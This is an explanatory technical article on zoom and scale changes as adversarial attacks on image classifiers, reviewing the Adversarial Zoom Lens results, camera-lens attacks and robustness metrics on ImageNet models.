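# Zoom and scale changes as adversarial transformations of image classifiers

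## What zooming does to the image a classifier sees

An image classifier is a program that gives a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "snail" or "street sign". Most modern classifiers are neural networks with millions of parameters learned from pictures that people have labelled. Magnifying, cropping or shrinking a picture can change its label, even though the same object remains in plain view. Zooming becomes an attack when someone chooses the magnification to produce a wrong label. It is then a type of spatial attack, which moves the content of an image by zoom, rotation, translation or warping without adding anything to its pixel values.

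### ImageNet and the preparation of a test image

Much of the research uses photographs from ImageNet, a collection of more than 14 million images sorted under the nouns of WordNet, a lexical database of English. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the yearly contest that ImageNet's organisers ran from 2010 on 1,000 of the categories. From 2012 the contest supplied about 1.28 million training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images. Paid online workers voted on whether each candidate picture showed the object, and a later check of 1,500 test images found five wrong labels. No category is a subtype of another, but some are very similar, such as the 120 breeds of dog.

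Each image has exactly one label, even if it shows several objects. A photograph of a strawberry beside an apple may be labelled only "strawberry", with nothing in the picture to indicate which fruit the label refers to. The classifier computes a score for each of the 1,000 classes and predicts the class with the highest score. Top-1 accuracy is the share of images for which that prediction matches the label. Because an image can show several objects, the contest ranked its entrants by a more lenient measure, top-5 error, which is the share of images whose label is not among the five highest-scoring classes. The winning top-5 error fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 2.25% in 2017, according to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), compared with about 5% for a trained person. The organisers then retired the classification track. The images are still used as a test set, and zoom studies mostly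 report top-1 accuracy.

Many image classifiers take a square of 224 by 224 pixels, so a program has to prepare each photograph first. The documentation for PyTorch's *resnet50*, a widely used version of the 50-layer network ResNet-50, gives the common recipe: resize the picture so that its shorter side measures 256 pixels, cut out the central 224 by 224 square, and rescale the pixel values. The central crop works well because photographers tend to put the subject in the middle. With this preparation, the network's original parameters reach 76.13% top-1 accuracy. A newer set reaches 80.858%, with the shorter side resized to 232 pixels instead of 256.

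This preparation already zooms in slightly. On a square photograph, the crop keeps 224/256, or 87.5%, of each side, so objects appear about 1.14 times as wide as they would if the whole photograph were used. On a photograph of 500 by 375 pixels, the crop keeps only about 57% of the area. Any magnification m therefore needs a reference framing, and the natural choice for m = 1 is the image the classifier would receive without further zooming.

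### The zoom as a map of coordinates

Digital zoom means cropping an image and resizing the crop to the original size. In *Impact of Scaled Image on Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, Hu and Shi (2022) clip the same number of pixels from the length and the width, then enlarge the remainder. The magnification m is the original side length divided by the remaining side length, so clipping 24 pixels from a 224-pixel side gives m = 1.12. If the image is not square, this method also stretches the content slightly. For example, clipping 60 pixels from each dimension of a 500 by 375 photograph magnifies it 1.14 times in one direction and 1.19 times in the other, whereas a strict zoom uses the same m for both.

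The same operation fits into one formula. Let u be the position of an output pixel, measured from the centre of the image. Its value comes from position u/m in the original:

output(u) = original(u/m)

*TSS* (2020), a paper on proofs of robustness, defines zooming by a factor m in terms of pixel numbers. Output column i takes its value from source column c + (i − c)/m, where c = (W − 1)/2 is the centre of an image W pixels wide. The map runs from output to source so that every output pixel gets a value. Pushing the source pixels outwards instead would leave gaps between them.

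For an image of width W = 224 and a zoom factor of m = 1.25, the centre is at column 111.5. The leftmost output column, column 0, is 111.5 pixels from the centre, so its source is 111.5 / 1.25 = 89.2 pixels from the centre, at column 22.3. The source of the rightmost column is at column 200.7. The zoom crops out everything outside these two positions.

There is no column 22.3, so the program has to interpolate. Bilinear interpolation averages the nearest pixels, giving closer ones more weight. Along a row, the value at 22.3 is 0.7 times the value at column 22 plus 0.3 times the value at column 23, so values of 100 and 200 give 130. In two dimensions, four pixels contribute, and for the top left corner of this example their weights are 0.49, 0.21, 0.21 and 0.09. This averaging softens edges, and *Mobile Computational Photography* (2021) describes bilinear enlargements as blurry. It contrasts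 bilinear interpolation with Lanczos interpolation, which uses a larger neighbourhood of pixels and requires more computation. Two programs that apply the same m can therefore produce slightly different pixels if they interpolate differently.

Zooming into the centre of an image by a factor of m keeps 1/m of each side and 1/m² of the area, which is 64% at m = 1.25, 44% at m = 1.5 and 25% at m = 2. How much of the object the crop removes depends on the object's original size. Russakovsky and colleagues found that in the average category of the ImageNet contest, an object occupies 35.8% of the image area. A square object of that size in the middle of a square image would touch all four edges at m ≈ 1.67. Larger or off-centre objects would start to lose parts at a lower m.

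The window can be off-centre. *Spatial Transformer Networks* (Jaderberg, Simonyan and colleagues, 2015) describes a network component that learns to crop and resize its own input. It uses the map source = s·u + t, where t shifts the window. If coordinates run from −1 to 1 across the image, the window stays inside the picture as long as t is no larger than 1 − s in either direction. Here s is the reciprocal of m, so a value of 0.8 zooms in by 1.25. In *TSS*, a factor of 0.8 shrinks the image instead, so it helps to check the convention before comparing numbers across papers.

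Zooming out is harder to do digitally because the output includes parts of the scene that the camera never recorded. At m = 0.7, the formula maps the leftmost output column to column −47.8 of the original image. The formula in *TSS* fills the missing area with black, so the photograph covers 49% of the frame and the black border 51%. A photograph taken from further back would not look like this, and a changed label may come from the border rather than the smaller object. For small rotations and shifts, *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) reports that experiments ruled out such black edges as the cause of the lost accuracy. That result may not hold for the much wider border of a strong zoom-out.

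A program can zoom out to m = 224/256 = 0.875 relative to the standard crop before it needs padding, by restoring the margin of real scenery that the usual preparation cuts off. In *ImageNet-Hard*, Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) resize the shorter side of each picture to 36 different lengths between 10 and 1,024 pixels before cutting out 224-pixel squares, and add black only where the resized picture is too small to fill the square. In *Adversarial Zoom Lens*, the paper that proposes zoom as an attack, Hu and Shi (2022) use a camera to zoom out and state that this cannot be done digitally, which is true of a whole photograph but not of a crop from one.

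Shrinking an image can also cause aliasing, in which fine patterns turn into false coarse ones. This happens because several source pixels map to each output pixel, but bilinear interpolation uses only the nearest four. Jaderberg and colleagues mention aliasing as a hazard of their own method. Well-designed resizing software reduces it by averaging over a larger neighbourhood first.

### Optical zoom, walking closer and other changes of view

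*Fixing the train-test resolution discrepancy* (Touvron, Vedaldi and colleagues, 2019) gives the image size of a flat object facing the camera as r = fR/Z, where R is the object's real size, Z is its distance and f is the focal length of the lens. Optical zoom increases f, which enlarges everything in view by the same factor. Digital zoom crops the image and enlarges the crop. *Zoom In, Scale Out* (Noor and Arifin, 2026) shows that the result is the picture a camera with a longer focal length would have taken from the same spot, apart from the missing detail. In a side-by-side comparison at 5×, *CosFly* (2026) shows that digital zoom blurs edges and loses fine texture that optical zoom preserves.

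Noor and Arifin study models that estimate distance from a photograph. They use controls to separate the effects of magnification and blur, and these would work equally well for a classifier. In one, they shrink an image to half size and enlarge it again, which loses as much detail as a 2× zoom but keeps the framing the same. In another, they treat a half-size copy of a photograph as the camera's output. They simulate digital zoom by cropping this copy and enlarging the crop, and optical zoom by cropping the same view from the full-size photograph, which provides real detail.

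If an experimenter crops the middle 1,000 pixels of a photograph 2,000 pixels wide and then reduces the crop to 224, the classifier receives a sharp image, much as if a longer lens had taken it. Zooming into the finished 224-pixel image by the same factor magnifies it too, but also blurs it. Two tests at the same magnification m may therefore measure different things.

Phones combine optical and digital zoom. *Mobile Computational Photography* explains that a phone is too thin for a lens whose focal length varies widely, so manufacturers add one or two fixed telephoto lenses and use digital zoom for the magnifications in between. Software that merges a burst of frames can recover some real detail, up to about 2× zoom.

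Walking closer changes Z, which enlarges near objects more than far ones. Suppose two posts of equal height stand 2 and 10 metres away. Doubling the focal length doubles the size of both in the image. Walking forward one metre doubles the near post, now 1 metre away, but enlarges the far one, now 9 metres away, by only 11%. The near post was five times as tall as the far one in the image and is now nine times as tall. No crop can reproduce this change of perspective. Hu and Shi, in both of their papers, treat zooming as equivalent to changing the distance. That is correct for the sign itself when a flat road sign is seen head-on, but it is an approximation for anything with depth. Noor and Arifin point out that a photograph magnified twice matches an unmagnified photograph of a scene squashed to half its depth, in which a car 4.5 metres long measures 2.25 metres.

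Lowering the resolution and shifting the crop often accompany a zoom, but they are separate changes. Shrinking an image and enlarging it again removes detail, but the object still fills the same share of the frame. Shifting the crop keeps the object the same size and changes part of its surroundings. Taesiri and colleagues cut nine windows at each size, arranged in a three-by-three grid, so magnification and position both vary, and either may cause a change in the label.

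### Adversarial examples, invariance and distance

*Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017) defines an adversarial example as an image x′ that looks similar to an original image x but gets a different label from the classifier. Checking whether the labels differ is easy. Checking whether the images look similar would require a formal account of human perception, which nobody has, so most researchers instead treat the images as lists of pixel values and require the distance between them to be below a small number ε.

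Two common distances are ℓ2, the square root of the sum of the squared differences, and ℓ∞, the largest single difference. Suppose an image has two pixels, with brightness 0.50 and 0.20, and an attacker changes them to 0.53 and 0.16. The differences are 0.03 and 0.04, so the ℓ2 distance is √(0.0009 + 0.0016) = 0.05 and the ℓ∞ distance is 0.04. If ε = 0.04, this change is allowed under the ℓ∞ distance but not under the ℓ2 distance. An image that is altered pixel by pixel within such a limit and then misclassified is called a norm-bounded adversarial example. *Nesterov Accelerated Gradient and Scale Invariance for Adversarial Attacks* (Lin, Song and colleagues, 2019), for example, sets the ℓ∞ limit at 16 on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255.

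Two images separated by a small distance look alike, but images can also look alike when the distance is large. If a bright pixel (0.9) and a dark pixel (0.1) change places, as they might when the content of an image moves by one pixel, the ℓ∞ distance is 0.8, far beyond any usual ε. *Affine-Invariant Robust Training* (2020) gives a similar example with handwritten digits, where a slight shift produces a large distance but leaves the digit perfectly legible. Zooming can also produce a large distance because it moves almost every pixel.

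The definition of an adversarial zoom therefore has to limit the magnification, m, instead. An attacker may choose any m within a stated range, and the attack succeeds if the classifier's label is wrong while the correct label stays the same. Invariance, meaning that the classifier gives the same label at every m in the range, would rule out such an attack. Invariance alone does not make a classifier good, since one that labeled every picture "snail" would be perfectly invariant. It is desirable only where the correct label also stays the same.

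"Scale" has several meanings in this literature. When Lin and colleagues report that neural networks have a "scale-invariant property", they are referring to "scale copies", which are the same image with its pixel values divided by 2, 4, 8 and so on. This darkens the picture without changing the size of anything in it. *Boost Adversarial Transferability by Uniform Scale and Mix Mask Method* (2023) observes that the image is nearly black after enough halvings. Touvron and colleagues use "scale" for the size of objects, and state that networks have no built-in scale invariance and must learn it from data. "Scaling" can also mean enlarging the network itself, and Hu and Shi use both this sense and the photographic one in a single paper. The "large scale" in the name of the ImageNet contest refers to the number of images and categories.

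## The adversarial zoom attack and its results

A zoom is adversarial if it meets three conditions at some magnification within the stated range. First, the image keeps its correct label, because a magnified snail is still a snail. Second, the classifier nevertheless changes its prediction. Third, an attacker or an ordinary user of the camera can produce the zoom.

Each premise can fail on its own. A tight crop may remove so much of the snail that nobody could identify it, or a wide view may include a second object that could just as well be the one labeled. The classifier may have been wrong before the zoom changed. And if only the camera's owner can move the lens, an outsider can't exploit the classifier's weakness.

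Hu and Shi presented the zoom attack in *Adversarial Zoom Lens*, which they released in June 2022 and revised in May 2023. They tested it on photographs that a program had cropped and enlarged, and on a stop sign that they photographed with a phone. Both tests mainly measured whether the classifier's answer changed.

### How the search works

In the digital version, the attacker crops N pixels from each dimension of a photograph, where N ranges from 0 to a limit ω, and enlarges what remains. In the physical version, the attacker sets a camera's zoom to a factor T between Γmin and Γmax. Hu and Shi intend these limits to keep the object recognisable.

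The attacker tries every allowed value in turn. Each time, the classifier processes the zoomed image and returns its scores, and the attacker records the score of the true class. The attacker keeps the value that gives the lowest score, then checks whether the classifier's label for that image is wrong. (The printed pseudocode has an inequality the wrong way round and would keep the highest score, but the text makes the intention clear.)

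The zoom search requires the classifier's scores but no gradients. A gradient describes how a score would respond to a small change in each pixel, and computing it normally requires the network's parameters. An attacker who can only submit images and read the output can still run the search, because it varies only one number. Trying every whole value of N from 0 to 60 takes 61 runs of the classifier. An attacker who alters a 224 by 224 pixel colour image value by value has 150,528 numbers to set.

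Choosing the value of N that gives the true class its lowest score can miss errors. Suppose that at N = 12 the classifier gives "snail" a score of 0.40 and "isopod" (a crustacean such as a woodlouse) 0.45, while at N = 30 it gives "snail" 0.30 and every other class less than 0.20. The search keeps N = 30, where the label is still right, and misses the error at N = 12. An attacker who checked the label at every value would find the error without needing the scores. The success rates from this search may therefore understate how often some value in its range causes an error.

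### What N means as a magnification

N is a number of pixels, so its effect depends on the size of the picture. On a side of W pixels, the magnification is m = W/(W − N). If N refers to the classifier's input, which is 224 pixels wide, N = 60 gives m = 224/164 = 1.37. If it refers to the original photograph, N = 60 gives 1.14 across and 1.19 down at 500 by 375 pixels, but only 1.06 across and 1.09 down at 1,000 by 750 pixels.

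Hu and Shi probably clipped the original photograph, because in their companion paper on scaled images they subtract the clipped pixels from the dimensions of the raw image. They use ten crops there, from N = 6 to N = 60.

The choice of reading affects both how severe the attack is and how much blur it adds. With N = 60, the crop keeps 74% of the area of the 500 by 375 photograph, but only 54% of the area of a 224-pixel square. Clipping the photograph leaves 440 by 315 real pixels, which is more than the classifier uses, so most of the blur from enlarging the crop disappears when the program shrinks the picture again. Clipping the 224-pixel input leaves 164 pixels to fill 224, and the resulting blur could cause some of the errors.

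On the more likely reading, the unequal magnification also makes everything in the 500 by 375 photograph about 5% taller relative to its width. Because ImageNet photographs vary in size, the same N corresponds to different values of m across the test. The lens factor T does not help convert N to m, because Hu and Shi's formula gives T = 0 when N = 0, while a camera that leaves the picture unchanged has a zoom of 1×.

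### The test on ImageNet photographs

Hu and Shi ran the digital search on six networks, testing each on 1,000 images it had classified correctly before the zoom. The search found a zoom that caused misclassification for 33.7% of the images on ResNet50, the most resistant network, and 51.0% on AlexNet, the least resistant. Worst-case accuracy, the share still classified correctly under the most damaging zoom found, therefore fell from 100% to 66.3% for ResNet50 and 49.0% for AlexNet.

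With 1,000 images per network, the sampling error is about three percentage points either way, so chance does not explain the gap between AlexNet and ResNet50. The real difference may be even larger than the measured gap, because AlexNet is less accurate and the images it classifies correctly are probably easier on average than those ResNet50 classifies correctly.

Choosing the zoom separately for each image seems to make the attack much stronger. In the companion paper, Hu and Shi applied the same N to every image. Their largest crop lowered a ResNet's accuracy from 85.83% to 74.97%, a net loss of about one in eight of the images it had classified correctly. With the per-image search, ResNet50 lost about one in three. The two experiments use different samples and possibly different ranges of N, so the comparison is rough, but the difference should be large if different images fail at different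 crops.

In one of the photographs, the label of a snail changes from right to wrong and back again as N grows. Similarly, in the companion paper, ResNet50 labels a snail as an isopod at one magnification and as a leaf beetle at another, with correct answers in between. On a photograph 500 pixels wide, going from N = 30 to N = 36 raises the horizontal magnification only from 1.064 to 1.078. A classifier can therefore be right at both ends of a range of magnifications and wrong within it, so a tester who checks only the ends would miss the error.

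The alternation also raises doubt about whether the object's size causes the label to change. A 1.3% change in magnification hardly alters the size of a snail, but it moves the points at which the program samples the picture. If the classifier only just gets an image right, almost any slight alteration may change the label, and the search makes many attempts on each image. Shifting the crop by a few pixels at a fixed magnification, with the same number of attempts, would be a useful control. Without it, the 33.7% measures how often cropping and enlarging can change a label, and the object's size may account for only part of that.

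### The stop sign and the phone camera

For the physical test, Hu and Shi photographed a stop sign from three distances and three angles. At each of these nine positions they used 17 zoom settings from 0.5× upwards, which makes 153 combinations. They claim a success rate of 100%. Their detailed results contain 65 wrong labels, most of them at the wide settings:

| Zoom setting | Combinations | Wrong labels | Share wrong |
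|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5× to 0.8× | 36 | 36 | 100% |
| Between 0.8× and 1.5× | 54 | 27 | 50% |
| 1.5× and above | 63 | 2 | 3% |
| All settings | 153 | 65 | 42% |

The 100% figure is correct if it means that an attacker with the full range of settings can find an error at every position. The attacker would not need to search, since 0.5× produces a wrong label at all nine positions. But an attacker who could only zoom in, to 1.5× or more, would succeed at two positions at most.

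The labels at 1.0× are a more serious problem for the claim. At that setting, the classifier was already wrong at all six positions 9 and 12 metres from the sign, so the zoom cannot have caused those errors. The digital test started with correctly classified images and would have excluded all six. Only the three positions at the remaining distance could show a zoom turning a correct label into a wrong one. At the other six, zooming in to 1.5× or more usually corrected the label.

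A simpler explanation is that the classifier fails when the sign is small in the frame. At 0.5× from 9 metres, the sign appears as small as it would at 1.0× from 18 metres. At 1.5× from 12 metres, it appears as large as it would at 1.0× from 8 metres.

At a distance of 9 metres, the main camera of a typical phone captures a scene roughly 12 metres wide and 9 metres high. After the standard resizing and cropping, a sign 75 centimetres wide would span about 21 of the 224 pixels across the classifier's input at 1.0×, 32 at 1.5× and 11 at 0.5×. The wide settings also bring other objects into the frame, and labelling the image as one of those may be as reasonable as labelling it as the sign.

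On most phones, the 0.5× setting uses a separate ultra-wide lens with its own sensor. Switching from 1.0× to 0.5× can therefore change the distortion, sharpness and colour of the picture as well as the size of the sign.

Hu and Shi say they used a camera for the wide settings because software cannot zoom out. But a program can crop the narrower views from a photograph taken at 0.5×, without any padding. The middle half of its width and height is the view at 1.0×, and the middle third is the view at 1.5×. If the photograph is 4,000 pixels wide, the middle third is still 1,333 pixels wide, far more than the classifier needs. One wide photograph per position could have supplied many of the settings in the test, all taken with the same lens, in the same light and at the same moment.

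### Who controls the zoom

An attacker has the most control when they supply the picture. Someone who uploads a photograph to a website that screens images with a classifier can crop it freely, and a crop looks less suspicious than added noise. The uploader may not see the classifier's scores, but can learn which crops get through from whether the site accepts or rejects each one.

Someone else's camera is harder to control, but many surveillance cameras have motorised zoom lenses that operators adjust over a network, and outsiders can sometimes gain access to them. CISA's *PTZOptics and Other Pan-Tilt-Zoom Cameras*, a 2025 advisory from the US government's cybersecurity agency, describes flaws in several manufacturers' cameras that could let a remote attacker run arbitrary commands or open the administration page with login details built into the software. Paganini's *Attackers Take Control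 of Dahua Cameras and Video Recorders Via Easy4IP* (October 2026) reported a Ukrainian warning that attackers could watch the video from another make of camera and change its settings.

Neither source mentions a zoom meant to fool a classifier. An intruder with this much control could turn the camera away, which requires no knowledge of the classifier. The zoom might still have an advantage, because an operator is likely to notice a camera facing a wall sooner than one with a slightly wider view.

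Hu and Shi name autonomous driving as a future target, but a car's camera usually has no zoom to control. Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2024) note in *Optical Lens Attack on Deep Learning Based Monocular Depth Estimation* that driving cameras typically have fixed-focus lenses. Their attack, LensAttack, mounts an extra lens in front of the camera. The lens makes objects look larger or smaller, so software that estimates distance from a single image places them too near or too far away.

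The attacker has to reach the car to attach the lens. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026) describes another attack that requires touching the camera, to make a small scratch on the lens or its protective cover. The scratch produces streaks in the picture and can look like ordinary wear. With an attached lens, the attacker also cannot choose a new magnification for each scene. The search in *Adversarial Zoom Lens* depends on that choice, so its success rates do not carry over to a fixed lens.

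Scale can also vary without an attacker, since photographers zoom as they like and a car's camera captures a sign at many sizes as the car approaches. In ordinary use nobody picks the worst view, so the relevant figure is the share of views that the classifier gets wrong, weighted by how often each occurs. In the phone test, 42% of all combinations produced a wrong label, but people do not use every setting equally often, so the error rate in ordinary use may differ.

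An approaching car also records many frames, and its software can combine them. At 50 kilometres per hour, the car goes from 12 metres to 9 metres from the sign in about a fifth of a second. Braking from that speed takes about 14 metres on a dry road, so a classifier that missed the sign at distances of 9 metres or more would be useless to the car even without an attack.

*In-distribution adversarial attacks on object recognition models using gradient-free search* (2021) describes an attack that changes only the camera's position, given by three numbers, and adds no noise. Starting from a view that the classifier labels correctly, the search finds nearby views that the classifier mislabels. It stays within the range of views that the training images came from, so an unfamiliar viewpoint is not enough to explain the errors. Unlike zooming a lens, moving the camera changes perspective and can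 reveal other sides of an object. The errors therefore support the general idea that framing alone can fool a classifier, but they are not evidence about magnification.

### Replications and later camera attacks

No one appears to have published a replication of either of Hu and Shi's tests. The 2023 survey *State-of-the-art optical-based physical adversarial attacks for deep learning computer vision systems* lists the zoom lens among attacks that manipulate the camera, alongside translucent stickers on the lens. It repeats the claim that the zoom lens attack was the first to succeed without adding a perturbation to the original image. The search over camera positions also adds no noise and came out a year before *Adversarial Zoom Lens*, though the claim may be true of attacks with a real zoom lens.

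The networks are also old. AlexNet dates from 2012, and the ResNet50 paper appeared at a conference in 2016. The six networks in the companion paper date from 2012 to 2018 and are all convolutional, meaning they apply the same small filters across the whole image. Taesiri and colleagues included two vision transformers, a newer kind of model that divides an image into patches and relates the patches to one another. They tried 324 combinations of size and position on each image and counted the image as correctly classified if any of them produced the right label, so their test measures the benefit of the best zoom rather than the effect of the worst one, which an attacker would look for.

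In *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) later tested LensAttack on five systems that combine a camera with radar, none of which are image classifiers. They simulated the attack on front-camera images from nuScenes, a public driving dataset. Two of the systems, RADIANT and CRN, were detectors, which find and locate objects. At the strongest setting, mean average precision, the standard score for detection, which runs from 0 to 1, fell from 0.363 to 0.270 for RADIANT and from 0.473 to 0.366 for CRN. The other three systems estimate depth, and the average error of one of them, Cam&mmWave, almost quadrupled.

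Blur lowered the detectors' scores about as much. The strongest Gaussian blur, which softens the whole picture evenly, reduced RADIANT's score to 0.272 and CRN's to 0.353. RADIANT's scores of 0.270 and 0.272 are so close that the attacks may have removed nearly all of the front camera's contribution, since they did not affect the car's other cameras. The radar data was also intact, but it did not make up for the damage to the images.

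## How often a change of scale changes the label

A classifier's accuracy over a range of zooms can vary widely depending on how the magnification for each image is chosen. Choosing at random gives the average accuracy, and choosing the most damaging magnification gives the worst-case accuracy. Choosing the most helpful one, which requires knowing the right answer, gives the best-case accuracy.

### Three ways to score a range of zooms

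Suppose a tester runs a classifier on n images at each of k magnifications. Let c(x, m) be 1 if the classifier labels image x correctly at magnification m, and 0 if it does not. Then:

average accuracy = (1/n) Σₓ [(1/k) Σₘ c(x, m)]

worst-case accuracy = (1/n) Σₓ [minₘ c(x, m)]

best-case accuracy = (1/n) Σₓ [maxₘ c(x, m)]

Take one photograph of a snail and five zooms:

| Magnification m | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
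|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted label | snail | isopod | snail | snail | leaf beetle |
| c(x, m) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The classifier labels this image correctly at three of the five magnifications, so the image contributes 0.6 to the average. It contributes 0 to the worst case, which requires a correct label at every magnification, and 1 to the best case, which requires only one.

Consistency compares each prediction with the classifier's own label at m = 1, whatever the correct label is. The label stays "snail" at two of the other four magnifications, so the consistency for this image is 0.5. A classifier that called the snail an isopod at all five magnifications would have a consistency of 1 and an accuracy of 0.

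The average accuracy does not determine the worst-case or best-case accuracy. A classifier that averages 60% over five zooms might label 60% of the images correctly at every zoom and the rest at none, so all three figures are 60%. Or it might label every image correctly at exactly three of the five zooms, which gives a worst case of 0% and a best case of 100%. Testing more magnifications can only lower the worst case and raise the best case, so neither figure means much unless the tester also lists the magnifications.

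### Average accuracy on enlarged images

In their paper on scaled images, Hu and Shi introduce a test set called ImageNet-CS. They drew 50 photographs from each of the 1,000 ImageNet categories and made ten zoomed copies of each, clipping between 6 and 60 pixels (N) from each dimension. This gives 500,000 zoomed images to compare with the 50,000 originals. The top-1 accuracies of the six networks they tested were:

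| Network | Uncropped | N = 30 | N = 60 | Points lost at N = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 85.83% | 81.61% | 74.97% | 10.86 |
| VGG19 | 82.51% | 77.55% | 69.46% | 13.05 |
| DenseNet | 82.14% | 78.54% | 72.31% | 9.83 |
| MobileNet | 80.70% | 76.71% | 69.75% | 10.95 |
| GoogleNet | 75.87% | 72.69% | 66.33% | 9.54 |
| AlexNet | 71.59% | 67.09% | 58.62% | 12.97 |

Accuracy falls at every step for every network except ResNet at N = 18, where the printed figure is 88.33%, higher than its accuracy on the uncropped photographs. This is a misprint. Hu and Shi's comparison of ResNets of different depths lists the same network, ResNet50, at 83.33% for N = 18, with identical figures at all the other crops.

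The zoom is mild, less than 1.2 times on a 500 by 375 pixel photograph, but at N = 60 it makes the networks misclassify 12% to 18% of the images they otherwise classify correctly.

Magnification may not be responsible for all of the loss. ResNet loses 1.23 points with the first crop, of six pixels, but only another 0.66 when the crop grows from six to twelve. In the other five networks, the first step causes two to three times as much loss as the second. Cropping six pixels from a photograph 500 pixels wide gives m = 1.012, which hardly changes the size of anything. But even the smallest crop requires the program to interpolate the whole picture again, and a one-off loss from that would explain the pattern.

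Hu and Shi's uncropped accuracies are suspiciously high. With the standard crop, Taesiri and colleagues measured 75.75% for ResNet-50 and 56.16% for AlexNet on ImageNet's validation images, about 10 and 15 points lower. Hu and Shi say they used the validation set, but it contains 50,000 images, or 50 per category, so drawing 50 from each category would select all of them and should reproduce the usual accuracies. They most likely drew from the training images, on which networks score higher because they have learned from them.

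If so, the absolute accuracies are too high for new photographs. The measured drops in accuracy could be too large, since a network might lose part of its advantage on a familiar picture as soon as the pixels change, or too small, because training normally includes random crops of the same pictures. The downward trend is probably real, but its size needs checking on images the networks were not trained on.

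### Average accuracy on shrunken images

Kirupakaran (2026), in *Image-Scale Robustness and Visual Recognition Performance*, tested the opposite change on 20 ImageNet classifiers from seven families, using validation images. The relative image scale s is 1 at the reference size and smaller for shrunken images. Dividing a classifier's accuracy at scale s by its accuracy at full size gives the share of its performance that it retains:

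R(s) = A(s) / A(1)

The characteristic scale is the smallest s at which R(s) is at least some threshold τ. If τ = 0.9 and a classifier has 80% accuracy at full size, it needs at least 72% accuracy to meet the threshold. If its accuracy is 74% at s = 0.6 and 70% at s = 0.5, the next smaller size tested, its characteristic scale is 0.6. A lower characteristic scale means the classifier tolerates more shrinking.

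More accurate classifiers had lower characteristic scales, with a correlation of r = −0.890. The fitted line is:

characteristic scale = 1.639 − 1.282 × accuracy

This predicts 0.74 for a classifier with 70% accuracy and 0.61 for one with 80%. Kirupakaran never gives the value of τ, so these numbers are useful for ranking classifiers but not for determining how much accuracy is left at those sizes.

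Dividing by A(1) does not create this correlation. A classifier with higher starting accuracy has to keep more correct answers to pass the same threshold, which by itself would raise its characteristic scale.

Accuracy alone explains 79.2% of the variation in characteristic scale, and adding parameter count raises this only to 79.3%. Parameter count by itself explains 37.3%, evidently because larger networks tend to be more accurate. Adding architectural family to accuracy raises the figure to 85.9%, but with 20 classifiers in seven families, chance could produce an increase that large. So small a sample could also easily miss a real difference between families.

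Kirupakaran also compares each classifier with the fitted line but appears to misread the sign of the residual, which is the observed characteristic scale minus the predicted one. A positive residual means that the classifier needs a larger image than its accuracy would suggest, and so tolerates less shrinking, but Kirupakaran interprets it as greater tolerance. By the paper's definition, Swin-T (+0.057) tolerates shrinking less well than expected and MobileNetV2 (−0.055) tolerates it better. The main correlation does not depend on this interpretation.

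It is also unclear how the shrunken pictures are prepared for the networks. A program may enlarge them again, so that the test measures only lost detail, or pad them with a border, which makes the object smaller in the frame. *CIVET* (2025) varies image size and object size separately. Changing the size of the whole image had a negligible effect on CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions. Making the objects smaller lowered accuracy in most cases, both for CLIP and for the other models tested.

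The ResNets in ImageNet-CS fit the pattern that more accurate models tolerate scale changes better. At N = 60, ResNet18 keeps 85.9% of its correct answers and ResNet152 keeps 88.8%, and the ResNets between them rank in order of depth. GoogleNet fits the pattern less well, since it keeps 87.4%, slightly more than ResNet50, which is much more accurate.

### Worst-case accuracy and how errors cluster

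Average accuracy gives only a loose upper limit on worst-case accuracy. Worst-case accuracy cannot exceed accuracy at any single magnification, so ResNet's is at most 74.97% over the ImageNet-CS crops. The per-image search in *Adversarial Zoom Lens* fooled ResNet50 on 33.7% of the images the model had classified correctly. If the search had the same success rate on the ImageNet-CS crops, ResNet's worst-case accuracy would be about 57%.

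Rescaling images can change many labels while barely changing average accuracy. In *Same Answer, Different Representations*, Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-VL-2B, a small vision-language model, which answers written questions about pictures. Each test used multiple-choice questions about some 3,500 images. Rescaling turned 95 right answers into wrong ones and 106 wrong answers into right ones. Together, these 201 changes raised accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points.

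Wani and colleagues tested eight padded or cropped versions of each image. A single version changed the answer 6.5% of the time, but at least one of the eight changed it for 16.9% of the images. They tested only one rescaled version per image, which changed 7.9% of the answers, so the 7.9% is not a worst case over a range of scales.

*Lost in Translation* (Shifman and Weiss, 2024) compares random and worst-case changes more thoroughly, using shifted crops. Shifman and Weiss resized each picture to 256 pixels and moved the 224-pixel crop window by a few pixels, so a thin strip of the real scene left the frame on one side and another entered on the opposite side. They kept only images in which the labelled object stayed fully visible in every crop. Their consistency measure is the probability that a random allowed shift leaves the predicted label unchanged. Their worst-case measure is the share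 of images whose predicted label stays the same under every allowed shift. Both measures compare the classifier's predictions with one another, so neither measures accuracy.

The models include two widely used image encoders, which turn a picture into a list of numbers for other programs to use. DINOv2 learned from unlabelled pictures, and OpenCLIP is an openly available version of CLIP. The share of labels that stayed the same was:

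| Model | Random, up to 1 pixel | Worst case, up to 1 pixel | Random, up to 9 pixels | Worst case, up to 9 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 97.60% | 93.45% | 95.87% | 84.16% |
| ResNet50 | 94.50% | 86.45% | 91.60% | 69.78% |
| OpenCLIP | 94.44% | 85.37% | 90.54% | 65.25% |

A random shift of up to nine pixels changes ResNet50's label 8.4% of the time, but an attacker who can choose the shift within that range succeeds on 30.2% of the images. The ratio between the two rates is similar for DINOv2 and OpenCLIP. DINOv2 is considerably more stable than ResNet50, while OpenCLIP is slightly less stable despite its far larger training set.

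The errors cluster in certain images. A random one-pixel shift changes ResNet50's label 5.5% of the time. If every shift had that chance independently, an attacker who could try four directions would succeed on 20% of the images, and one who could try eight would succeed on 36%. The measured success rate is 13.6%, so some images must change label under many different shifts, while most resist all of them. Multiplying average probabilities therefore doesn't give the worst-case rate.

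An encoder's output can be unstable even when the label is stable. Shifman and Weiss also used the encoder's output to find which of 1,300 photographs of the same class was closest to the test image. A one-pixel shift could change the closest photograph for 38% of the images with DINOv2 and 43% with OpenCLIP. This matters for programs that use the encoder's output directly, such as image search.

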